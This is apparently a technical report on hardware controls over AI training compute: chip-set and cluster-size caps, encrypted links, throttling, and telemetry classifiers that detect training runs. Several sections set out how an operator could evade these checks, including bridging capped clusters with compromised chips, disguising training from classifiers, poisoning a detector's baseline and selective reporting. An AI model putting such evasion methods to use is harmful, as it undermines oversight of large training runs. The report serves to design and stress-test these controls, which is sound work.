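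A retrofit looks difficult for the same reason. Nvidia's H100 already has a root of trust and its own keys, but the servers around it may contain network cards and processors that cannot take part in the scheme. Somebody would also have to record which chips belonged to each pod and persuade the owner to install the new firmware. The agency's questions about time and cost to market suggest it was thinking of new products.

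### Replacing failed chips

A strict fixed set treats a replacement chip as unauthorised, so the owner could not replace accelerators that fail in ordinary use. If 5 per cent failed each year, a pod of 256 would lose about 13 in its first year.

The simplest remedy is to include spares in the original list. A pod might contain 256 authorised accelerators but normally use 240, leaving 16 to replace any that fail. The owner would pay for hardware that mostly sat idle, and the pod would still shrink once the spares ran out. Replacing a whole server or rack would not help, because the new parts would also need to be on the list.

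Alternatively, the manufacturer could issue a new signed list that removed the failed chip and added its replacement. This would keep the pod at full size but allow its membership to change, which the design was meant to prevent. An owner could report working chips as broken to collect more of them, so the manufacturer would probably want the old chip back. The remaining chips would also have to reject the previous list, or the owner could return to it later, as owners of mining cards returned to old drivers.

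Export rules complicate such repairs further. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked the agency to confirm that moving an already authorised item for repair would not require new permission, and warned of business interruptions if it did. A fixed set would require technical approval on top of any legal approval the repair needed. For a customer in China, both approvals might depend on an American company or government office, which would strengthen the suspicion the association described.

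### What a pod of 256 chips could train

The number of chips in a pod matters because it limits how much computation a training run can perform in a given time. The total is

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation here means the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves in practice. Suppose that each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an H100 with 16-bit numbers, and achieves 40 per cent of it. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so a pod of 256 performs

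256 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 8 × 10^23 operations.

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The pod's total is under a hundredth of that. At the same speed and utilisation, other pod sizes give these results:

| Chips in pod | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 2.2 × 10^23 | 110 years |
| 256 | 8.0 × 10^23 | 31 years |
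| 1,024 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 years |
| 8,192 | 2.5 × 10^25 | just under 1 year |

A developer confined to one pod of 256 therefore could not train a model at that threshold in any useful time. But many capable models fall below it. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on its H800s. A pod of 256 H800s would take about fifteen months to do the same, if it worked as efficiently. That might be too slow for a company to stay competitive, but a government that wanted a particular model might be willing to wait. A developer could also use the pod to adapt an existing model, which usually takes much less computation than training one from scratch.

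The developer's other option is to buy many pods and join them over their permitted slow links. About 126 pods, or 32,000 chips, could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days if they lost no time to communication, but with ordinary data parallelism they would lose nearly all of that time. For a model of DeepSeek-R1's size, each pod would have to send about 2.7 terabytes at every update, which takes 44 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second. The pods could therefore make only about 2,900 updates in 90 days, compared with nearly 780,000 if each update took ten seconds. Larger training steps would recover some of the loss, and low-communication training could recover much more. How well the fixed set works therefore depends on the outside speed limit as well as the number of chips inside. According to Shah, the researchers who proposed limits between clusters left the best value for further study.

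Faster chips would also weaken a limit on the number of chips. If each accelerator became ten times faster, a pod of 256 could perform 8 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, and training V3 would take weeks instead of more than a year. Regulators could set a smaller pod size for each new generation, but they could not shrink the pods they had already approved. An adjustable cap, which an authorised party can change after sale, would let them shrink those pods too.

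## Encrypted links and adjustable caps on cluster size

O'Gara and colleagues describe the adjustable cap as a looser alternative to RAND's fixed set. The owner could choose which chips to connect, up to the limit, and replace a failed chip with any other genuine one. The cap is only a proposal, although Nvidia's recent products contain some of the encryption hardware it would need.

### Counting the members of a cluster

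As in the fixed set, each chip would have its own secret key and would check another chip's identity before exchanging data with it. It would also count the chips it communicates with and refuse to connect to any that would take the count above the cap. A regulator or another trusted party would change the cap by sending a signed instruction. Chips would check periodically for a new cap and restrict or close their links if the cap had fallen. A variant would cap the total bandwidth between chips instead of their number.

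The chips also need a shared list of members, because limiting the number of partners per chip would not limit the size of a ring. Each chip would reject any list longer than the cap, and would open a fast link only to a chip that is on its list and holds an identical one. Any two chips joined by a chain of links would then have the same list, so the whole group could be no larger than the cap, however the operator arranged the chips.

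Each chip must also use only one list at a time, or it could pass data from one group to another. Even then, an operator might move a chip to a new group with the old group's gradients still in its memory. According to NVIDIA's driver release notes, *Version 582.16(Windows)* (2026), its software for managing NVLink normally requires a GPU to be reset when it moves between NVLink partitions, but a "trusted" mode lets it move without a reset. The operator chooses the mode, whereas for a cap the chip itself would have to enforce the reset.

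### Why the links need encryption

An identity check identifies the chip at the other end of a link when the link opens, but the owner could still copy data as it passes along the cable and feed it to a second cluster. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest that high-performance chips encrypt everything they send to other chips. Copied data would be useless without the key, so whoever issued the keys would decide which chips could join a cluster.

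The chips would also have to reject data from outside the group, because receiving gradients from a second cluster is as useful as sending gradients to it. AES-GCM, a standard method that Nvidia uses, encrypts each message and attaches a tag, which the receiver recomputes to check that the message came from a holder of the key and has not been altered.

Like the fixed set, encryption has to cover every fast route, including the one over PCIe through the host. Using that route would slow training, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to PCIe to deter this further. But the host must be able to read some data, such as the finished model, so a usable design needs an unencrypted channel that is too slow to join two clusters.

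Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, made a rough estimate of what encryption would cost on an H100. The chip can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second, its NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes per second, and AES-GCM takes about 75 operations per byte. The share of the chip's computing power needed is therefore

(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3 per cent.

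Encrypting PCIe traffic alone would take about 0.5 per cent. Dedicated circuits could do the work more efficiently, without making the gradients wait for the ordinary arithmetic units. A chip without such circuits could instead confirm its partners' identity by sending them occasional random challenges. That would leave most of the traffic unprotected, and O'Gara and colleagues expect it to be less secure.

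### The FlexHEG design

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) is a proposed general mechanism that could apply many different rules to AI chips, including a limit on cluster size. The sealed "guarantee processor" that Ansari describes comes from this proposal. In the version most relevant to clusters, all data entering or leaving the accelerator pass through this processor or through a buffer it can read, an arrangement that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. The interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, so nobody has to trust the accelerator's reports of its own activity.

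To form a cluster under the protocol, the operator first declares every device and which others it may send data to. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the devices its accelerator needs to reach. It then gets their public keys, either from an outside authority that must approve the connections or from a locally stored table. Next, it generates a random session key for its outgoing data, encrypts a copy for each approved recipient and sends the copies out. Each recipient decrypts its copy and uses the key to read the sender's data. Recipients can also check for themselves that the authority approved the connection.

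Asking an outside authority helps enforcement because the authority sees the whole declaration before work starts, so it can count the chips in a ring as easily as in any other pattern. It can also attach a time or bandwidth limit to its approval. The local table is more private and works without a network connection, but the guarantee processors must then apply the cap themselves and make sure the operator has given them all the same declaration.

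The protocol uses one key per sender because training often sends the same data to many chips, but distributing the keys still takes work. If every chip in a group of 256 had to communicate with every other, the group would exchange 65,280 encrypted keys, and a group of 100,000 would exchange about ten billion. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a central service could reduce this work. Some network switches add up gradients in transit, which they cannot do when the gradients are encrypted. Such a switch would need its own guarantee processor and keys.

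A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), mentions another technique, continuous group key agreement, as a way for the processors to authenticate information from one another, but does not work out a protocol. Cryptographers developed the technique for group messaging. The members jointly derive a shared key and replace it whenever somebody joins or leaves, so a departed member cannot read later messages. The technique would suit a cluster in which chips fail and need replacing, or one that has to shrink because the cap has fallen. It keeps the members' keys synchronised but does not limit the number of members, so the processors would still have to refuse additions above the cap.

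### The maximum cluster size rule

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a "maximum cluster size" rule based on the fixed set. By default, a chip would communicate very slowly with all others. A user who wanted a small cluster would ask a group of chips to form one. The chips would confirm that they agreed on the membership and that their combined speed was below a threshold, and would then communicate quickly only with each other. These small clusters would be exempt from FlexHEG's more demanding rules, such as checks on how a developer trains a model.

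The threshold is in operations per second, so it would not allow more computing power as chips became faster. A threshold that allowed 256 chips of one generation would allow only 25 chips that were ten times faster, without anyone having to issue a new cap.

The rule is also more flexible about outside traffic than the example in the 2023 US request. The speed limit could apply to an average over several days, so an operator could load data quickly at the start of a job and remove results quickly at the end. At an average of 1 gigabyte per second, a cluster could move about 260 terabytes in three days, and loading DeepSeek-R1 would use about half a per cent of that. Fast backups could be exempt if only the same cluster could decrypt them. The chips might also lift the limits for a workload that a regulator had signed, such as inference on a model known to be safe.

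To set the threshold, regulators would first decide how much computation makes a training run dangerous. They would then choose a cluster size at which nobody could feasibly reach that amount, even by combining many small clusters over slow links. Petrie and colleagues recommend a cautious figure, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. They also see little point in setting the threshold below the cluster size that people could already build from chips without the mechanism.

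### Who can change the cap

Raising the cap is technically simple, since an owner who wants a higher limit will install the instruction. Lowering it is harder because the owner can keep the chips offline or discard the message. Petrie and colleagues would address this with licences that expire. A chip would stop working unless it regularly received a new signed licence, and the licence could also require the chip to have the latest rules. Somebody could deliver the licence by hand to an isolated data centre. If licences were renewed every three months, an owner could ignore a lower cap for up to three months.

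Anyone able to lower a cap could also cripple somebody's data centre. In the FlexHEG design, each change would need signatures from an agreed number of parties, for example five out of seven, so that no single government could impose it. As a second protection, Petrie and colleagues would let owners return permanently to a basic set of rules that might contain only a maximum cluster size. This would prevent regulators from using updates to impose ever more intrusive controls, but it would also prevent them from lowering the cap below the size in the basic rules, even if better training methods later made that size dangerous.

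### Encryption in current chips

Nvidia encrypts links for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data and models from the company or administrator running the machine. The customer's work runs in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated environment whose contents the host cannot read. The protection has spread from the link between processor and GPU to the links between GPUs:

| Nvidia generation | Processor–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic over NVLink | Largest protected group |
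|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | Encrypted | Not encrypted | 8 GPUs |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encrypted | Encrypted | 8 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | 72 GPUs |

The Hopper and Blackwell details come from *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). NVLink encryption on the B200 needed a later driver. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum confirmed that it worked on eight-GPU systems with the 590 driver (*How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*). VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that the Vera Rubin rack encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA now lists the rack as in full production.

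Encryption appears to reduce speed only modestly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that confidential computing reduced a large language model's throughput on B300 GPUs by between 1 and 7.5 per cent. The test covered only inference, so it does not show how much encryption would slow training, in which chips exchange much more data.

Neither customers nor outside authorities can use these features as a binding cap today. When the virtual machine starts, its driver and the GPU's firmware set up a temporary session key, which disappears when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. No third party issues the key or approves the group. A customer can verify a GPU's identity before trusting it with secrets, and could refuse to work with GPUs that are not on an approved list, but this restriction is voluntary. An owner who wanted a larger cluster could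 leave confidential computing switched off.

Nvidia is in a stronger position because it signs the GPU's firmware. It could presumably write firmware that encrypted the links at all times and set up keys only when given an approved membership list. Anyone else would need Nvidia's help. The change would also have to cover traffic between racks.

Confidential computing also assumes a different attacker. It protects a customer from the machine's operator, but a cap must hold when the customer and the operator are the same organisation and that organisation wants to break it. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe sophisticated physical attacks as outside the scope of Nvidia's protections.

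A specially built network card might provide a cap without the chipmaker's help. Many network cards can already encrypt the traffic between nodes. Petrie and Aarne propose using the card as the interlock, and note that Amazon already installs its own cards in its 72-GPU Nvidia racks. NVLink traffic bypasses the card, so the card could limit how many racks work together but not how many GPUs communicate inside one. The card would also need an enclosure to stop the owner from putting the original back. A guarantee processor built into the accelerator would be harder to remove, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work to displace older ones in leading AI development. The FlexHEG prototype they mention measures power use, so it does not test whether a processor can control cluster membership.

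### Bridging separate clusters

The most serious objection to a cap is that an attacker may need to break only a few chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an operator could use data parallelism to split a training run among clusters that each obey the cap. The chips within each cluster would combine their gradients as usual, and a few compromised chips would then exchange the totals between clusters. The other chips would still behave correctly, because each compromised chip is a genuine member of its cluster.

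The cost of evasion therefore depends mainly on the number of clusters. If N is the total number of chips, c the cap, b the number of compromised devices per cluster and k the cost of compromising one, then

cost ≈ b × (N/c) × k,

compared with N × k if the attacker had to break every chip.

Performing 10^26 operations in 90 days would take 126 pods of 256 chips, each sending about 2.7 terabytes per update. A fast modern network card carries 100 gigabytes per second, so one compromised device could send a pod's update in 27 seconds, and three could send it in 9. With three in each pod, the attacker would need to compromise 378 of the 32,256 devices, or about 1.2 per cent. If each took a specialist one working day, as in Rohlf's example, the work would take a year and a half, compared with 129 years for all the devices. Lowering the cap would increase the work only in proportion. Halving it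 to 128 chips would double the number of pods and so the number of devices to compromise.

This weakens an assumption in the FlexHEG proposals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) states that an attacker would have to compromise a large number of chips to break rules on AI development. That holds for a rule that each chip applies to its own work, but compromising a few hundred chips might be enough to break a cap on cluster size.

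One response is to make each device much harder to break. The FlexHEG enclosure would contain sensors, such as a fine conducting mesh in its walls, and would erase the keys or disable the chip if somebody cut through the enclosure. A few small security processors with the highest US government rating for physical protection already work this way, and nobody has publicly broken the current models. But an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat that must escape through the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne also think state attackers can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. That cost matters more once bridging has reduced the number of devices an attacker needs.

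Inspections are a more promising response if the owner admits inspectors, because tampering that leaves visible marks is risky even when it affects few chips. In the example above, an inspector who examined 200 of the 32,256 chips at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 378 compromised ones. This assumes that inspectors always recognise the marks and that the owner cannot hide or swap chips before the visit. Petrie and Aarne propose that chips could also send frequent signals that all is well, so that inspectors know which ones to examine first.

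FlexHEG's designers also suggest tracking the computation itself. Each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to its results, stating how many operations produced them, and other processors would refuse to combine results whose total exceeded a limit. Gradients arriving over a bridge would then need receipts too. An attacker could try to disguise the gradients as training data. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it can be solved if developers keep records of their data for inspection. A compromised guarantee processor could also sign a false receipt, so the method works best when the attacker has broken into the network without obtaining a processor's keys.

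Aarne and Petrie propose that rival countries could each supply a guarantee processor for the same chip, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. This would protect well against a flaw that one country had hidden in its own processor. It would protect less well against an owner who opened the enclosure and could reach both processors, unless each country also supplied an enclosure, one inside the other.

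The one-key-per-sender protocol also lets every recipient of a sender's key forge messages from that sender, so one compromised device could impersonate others in its cluster. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally use their private keys, which recipients do not have, to sign a summary of what they have sent. These signatures would expose forgeries but would not stop a compromised device from passing on data that it is entitled to read.

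### Responding to a violation

A chip that detects a breach of the cap can respond without shutting down. The mildest response would be to keep the unauthorised link slow, which stops the excess chips from contributing much and leaves the rest of the cluster working. FlexHEG's guarantee processor could also block all outside communication or reduce the chip's power, and the licensing authority could decline to renew the chip's licence. All of these responses are reversible. Permanently disabling the chip, for example by connecting thousands of tiny one-way switches across it, is a response to physical tampering, where a delay might let the attacker remove the mechanism. A false alarm would then mean losing a working chip. If one chip in 10,000 triggered by mistake each year, a cluster of 32,000 would lose about three a year.

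*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes four controls that slow a chip by adjustable amounts. They reduce the size or speed of the chip's shared cache, or restrict access to the small memories beside its processing units. Ma and Forzani designed the controls to restrain an AI model that misbehaves while running, but they could also be used to respond to unauthorised clustering. In a detailed simulation of an A100 running inference, cutting a resource to one-eighth reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. The chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second. The added circuitry was negligible for a chip of that size.

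Shrinking the cache slowed the phase in which a model reads a request by 80 per cent but had almost no effect on the phase in which it writes the answer. Adding delay to the cache slowed mainly the writing phase. Training, like reading a request, processes many tokens at once, so a smaller cache might slow training while sparing the writing phase of inference, but Ma and Forzani did not test training.

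Their work does not specify how a chip would learn of a violation. They assume that a separate detector or a trusted authority sends a signal, which the chip verifies cryptographically, and that an attacker cannot alter the chip itself. The controls would have to be designed into new chips, although existing chips can already lower their clock speeds, which was effective but less selective in the simulation.

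Slowing individual chips is also less precise in a cluster than on a single machine, because training is synchronous and every chip must wait for the slowest. Cutting one chip's speed by 80 per cent could make a run on 10,000 chips take up to five times as long. Throttling would work against a real violation even if only a few chips detected it, but a single false alarm could slow a lawful run just as much. Slowing only the link to an unapproved chip would avoid most of this damage, if the mechanism could identify that link.

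## Recognising a training run from readings taken on the chip

Firmware or a driver could collect a chip's telemetry, the readings it reports about itself, such as power draw and memory use. A classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) could then label the chip's work as training or something else. This approach lets chips connect freely, whereas a cap on cluster size restricts connections but doesn't require any knowledge of what the chips are doing. Several such classifiers performed well in tests in 2026, but the tests on real hardware covered at most eight GPUs in one server.

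### How much work, and what kind

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two tasks that cloud companies could perform for a regulator. Compute accounting estimates how many operations a customer has used, and workload classification determines what kind of work they were used for. Enforcing a rule against large training runs requires both. A customer who rents 1,000 chips for a month could use the same number of operations to train one large model, train ten small ones or serve a finished model. A classifier can recognise training on one chip without showing whether the whole run is large enough for the rule to apply.

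The simplest estimate of total operations uses billing records, multiplying the peak speed of the rented chips by the rental time and an assumed utilisation. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. The speed and utilisation assumed earlier for fixed-set pods give about 32,000 chips, so the assumptions alone can nearly double the answer. Measurements of instructions, memory traffic, link traffic and power can improve the estimate, but they give only an upper limit for any one job, because some of the operations may belong to another job.

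An operation counter that the owner cannot alter would be more direct. Ansari describes a design with thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, each holding a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would occupy less than 1 per cent of an H100, but no working prototype exists.

Power draw is a poor substitute for a counter if the operator is trying to cheat. The energy used per operation depends on the number format, the values multiplied, where the data are stored and the supply voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore run the declared work efficiently and spend the energy saved on hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work the saved energy could pay for:

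hidden operations = [(r_high − r_low) × C + ΔE] / r_hidden.

Here C is the number of declared operations, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, ΔE is the uncertainty in the energy used for everything else, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

On Nvidia's A100, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 1.16 times the most work the machine could have done in the declared number format. The ratio can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. The limit fell to 0.059 when the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions applied. On a cluster of 32,000 chips of H100 speed running for 90 days, even that lower limit would allow about 1.5 × 10^25 hidden operations, more than the 10^25 at which the EU's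 AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

### What training looks like in the readings

A busy chip may be doing something other than training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that on an H100, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the training range in 101 of 286 non-training configurations. The closest match was the phase of inference in which a language model reads a prompt. Writing the answer depends more on memory speed. It also draws less power, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025).

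Changes in the readings over time are more distinctive. Inference and training both include a forward pass, but a training step follows it with a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, and then an optimiser update, which changes the parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update made training especially recognisable because it appears as a brief, deep dip in power.

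Chips that train a model together pause at the same time to exchange gradients. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, synchronised changes across its GPUs caused power swings of tens of megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a cycle of about a second, with power falling by around 30 per cent during the exchange. On an A100 training alone, the training steps changed the power draw by only about 0.4 per cent. A deep, regular dip therefore suggests that a chip is working with others, but the dip could look much the same whether the group has eight chips or 8,000.

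### Rahman and Tajdari's experiment

Earlier classifiers had identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings, but Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later. They made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

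They recorded nine signals once a second from NVML, Nvidia's management library: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Reading these signals does not measurably slow the chip. By contrast, Rahman and Tajdari cite a scheme that used Nvidia's detailed profiling tool and added at least 1,200 per cent to running time.

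The researchers cut the recordings into windows of 5 to 60 seconds and calculated 166 features for each. Most were simple statistics, such as the average and spread of each signal. Others measured how regularly a signal repeated or how memory use grew at the start of a job. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 400. In the version meant for deployment, one forest separates AI from other work and a second separates training from inference. The second ignores absolute levels of power and memory, so an operator cannot disguise training as inference just by matching the levels typical of inference.

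With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time on runs excluded from its training data. It correctly identified 98.9 per cent of training and misclassified 3.06 per cent of other work as training. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the training data, accuracy on that model was still above 99 per cent. However, classifiers fitted to a single consumer card often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips.

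The tests against evasion ran in five rounds. In each, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. It always recognised a disguise after retraining, so the more informative test is how well it recognised one that they had held back:

| Kind of disguise | Detected by a classifier trained on no disguises | Detected by a classifier trained on other disguises |
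|---|---|---|
| Altering utilisation | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combining methods on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading disguised training over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | not tested | 43–87% |

The last row matters most for a government determined to cheat. With access to the previous version of the classifier, Rahman and Tajdari could hide training from it up to 94 per cent of the time. An operator who obtained a copy of the classifier could privately test ways of hiding training until one worked.

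Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics favours the defender, because training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. But an operator can explain high energy use by claiming to have run inference on many tokens, so the argument is strong only if the verifier knows how many tokens the chips processed.

The high detection rates for several GPUs are encouraging for cluster detection, but all those GPUs were in one server. Rahman and Tajdari say the classifier learned to recognise patterns in NVLink traffic. None of its nine signals measures NVLink, so it must have picked up any such patterns indirectly. Rahman and Tajdari also expect training across many servers to remain distinctive because it needs so much communication. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The experiment also left out inference services with many simultaneous users, which a real data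 centre would often run.

### Tests with an external probe

Software under the operator's control normally reads the chip's telemetry, and it could be used to fake readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

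They also recorded 680 traces of disguised training, and tested the classifier on each of four disguises after leaving that disguise out of its training data. It detected at least 99 per cent of the traces for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth, which updates a small fraction of the model's parameters in between ordinary inference. Adding a rule to detect the optimiser's power dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so an operator who used them would need more chips or more time.

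Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried to detect disguised training without having to anticipate the disguise. The operator declares the permitted work, the verifier records it running on the operator's own hardware, and a detector flags anything that looks different from those recordings. On one H200, the detector found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds.

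The operator can defeat the detector by secretly training while the verifier is making the recordings, because the detector then treats training as normal. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero, without causing false alarms that could have alerted the verifier. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters and ran on one chip, so larger systems may also vary more in their normal behaviour.

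### From the meter to the verifier

On-chip readings are less useful because a verifier cannot trust them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that the H100 has no sealed log and that anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their results conditional on three protections that hardware would have to provide: a tamper-resistant path from the counters to the monitoring software, a signed channel to the verifier, and secure boot for the monitoring software.

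With these protections, the verifier could collect readings by attestation. At an unpredictable time, it would send the chip a fresh random number. The chip would return a signed report containing that number, a measurement of its firmware and the running total from a secure meter, which might count operations, memory traffic or bytes sent. The verifier would then compare the total with the one in the previous report. The total should only increase, even if the chip loses power, so a lower figure would show that someone had tampered with the meter. To survive a power loss, the total has to be saved in permanent memory, which is too slow to record every operation and wears out if the chip writes to it too often. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total about once an hour and adding a small store of charge so that the chip can save it once more if the power fails.

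The chip could send the totals themselves, or it could run the classifier and sign only the result. The second option reveals less, but the classifier would then need the same protection as the meter. Otherwise, an operator could replace it with one that labels everything as inference.

Monfared and colleagues propose a method for chips with no trusted meter. The verifier sends a GPU random calculations and times the answers, and a late answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else. Some calculations use the circuits that do most AI arithmetic, while another test checks whether data are in the GPU's own memory. The method can indicate that a chip is in use but not what it is doing, and Monfared and colleagues present its results as rough indicators rather than proof. It also uses computing time and power that the owner would rather use for other work.

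### From single chips to a cluster

Signed readings cover only the chips that send them. Suppose an operator trains on 32,000 chips for 90 days and performs 10^26 operations, but only 8,000 of the chips report. The verifier would calculate a total of 2.5 × 10^25 operations, even though every signature was valid. O'Gara and colleagues call this selective reporting and conclude that a verifier must know which devices belong to a cluster before relying on the cluster's totals.

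A register of every chip sold would help, because the verifier could ask about chips that send no readings. But chips that have failed, been resold or not yet been installed also send none, so the verifier might have to inspect some of them. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, collects readings only from machines that somebody has enrolled. Limits on traffic between nodes have a similar gap.

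Even complete reporting from the accelerators' own counters would not show which chips are working together. If 32,000 chips all report training, they might be running one forbidden job or 125 permitted jobs on 256 chips each. Network records could distinguish the two cases.

The timing of training steps offers another way to group the chips. Each step finishes only when the slowest GPU does, so an overheating chip or a congested link slows the whole run. If thousands of chips slowed down and recovered at the same moments, they would very probably belong to the same job. None of the hardware experiments described here tested whether readings from separate servers could be matched in this way. Matching them would require accurate timestamps and probably more than one reading a second.

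Kimpson and colleagues tested a related idea on simulated power readings for a whole data centre. Synchronised power swings from N chips grow in proportion to N, whereas unrelated fluctuations grow only as √N, so the rhythm of a large run stands out. Their detector follows the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It recognised at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1 per cent of windows. It needed at least two readings a second, and detection fell to 33 per cent with only one.

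The most effective disguise tested varied the amount of work in each step and hid 13 per cent of runs for a full day. In a small training test, it required 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. Some lawful work, including large batches of inference and servers that only read prompts, has a rhythm similar to that of training. The simulation assumed that one job used 90 per cent of the AI power. A forbidden run would be harder to find if it shared a building with several other large jobs.

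A verifier might obtain the same signal by adding up signed power readings from individual chips. This would link on-chip readings to the cluster's size much more directly than classifying each chip separately, but it would again depend on complete reporting.

### How many lawful jobs a classifier would flag

Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that a regulator monitors 10,000 jobs a month, of which 9,000 are inference or other work, 999 are permitted training runs and one is a forbidden run. If the classifier judges each job once, with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, it will flag

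9,000 × 0.0306 + 999 × 0.989 ≈ 275 + 988 = 1,263

lawful jobs for one real violation. There is a 98.9 per cent chance that it will also flag the forbidden run, or about 43 per cent if the operator uses the most effective disguise from their tests. Most of the lawful jobs really are training runs, so a better classifier would not remove them from the list.

Knowing the size of each job would help much more. Suppose that only 100 of the jobs use more than 1,000 chips, and that these are 90 non-training jobs, nine permitted training runs and the forbidden one. If the regulator considers only these, the number of lawful jobs flagged falls to about 12, or to about three if developers have declared the nine permitted runs in advance. But separate readings from individual chips do not show how many chips each job uses.

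A continuous monitor checks 2,880 windows of 30 seconds each day, so a 3.06 per cent error rate would produce about 88 false flags a day on each chip. A monitor must therefore wait for repeated evidence. Kimpson raised an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive windows were flagged, and had one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

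Monitoring whole facilities requires far fewer decisions. Kimpson and colleagues also designed a test that accumulates evidence over a day, with a target of one false alarm per 1,000 facility-days. At that rate, a regulator watching 100 data centres would investigate a false alarm about once every ten days. That is manageable if real data centres behave like the simulated ones.

### Privacy

Chip owners can object that reporting might leak their secrets, and O'Gara and colleagues add that fear of leaks could push developers to race faster. They cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which had a back door that let US agencies listen to phone calls. Criticism over privacy and security flaws prevented its wide adoption.

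Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's structure from detailed physical readings, and others that reconstructed users' text from how a model divided its work among its parts. An outsider with millions of readings a second from a chip might therefore learn more than whether the chip was training a model.

The usual reply is that coarse readings are enough, and the experiments largely support this for classification. Rahman and Tajdari needed only one reading a second of general quantities such as power and temperature, and never looked at code, data or model parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp could keep just one in 256 of their readings and lose little accuracy. A verifier who measures only a building's total power learns even less about any particular chip.

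Even coarse readings are commercially sensitive. They could show a competitor when a company started a large training run, how long it lasted and roughly how much computing power it used. Aggregating the readings would hide some of this, but the verifier would have to trust whoever combined them to include every chip. Having each chip analyse its own readings and report only a signed verdict would protect the owner better, but the verifier could not then look for a rhythm shared across many machines.

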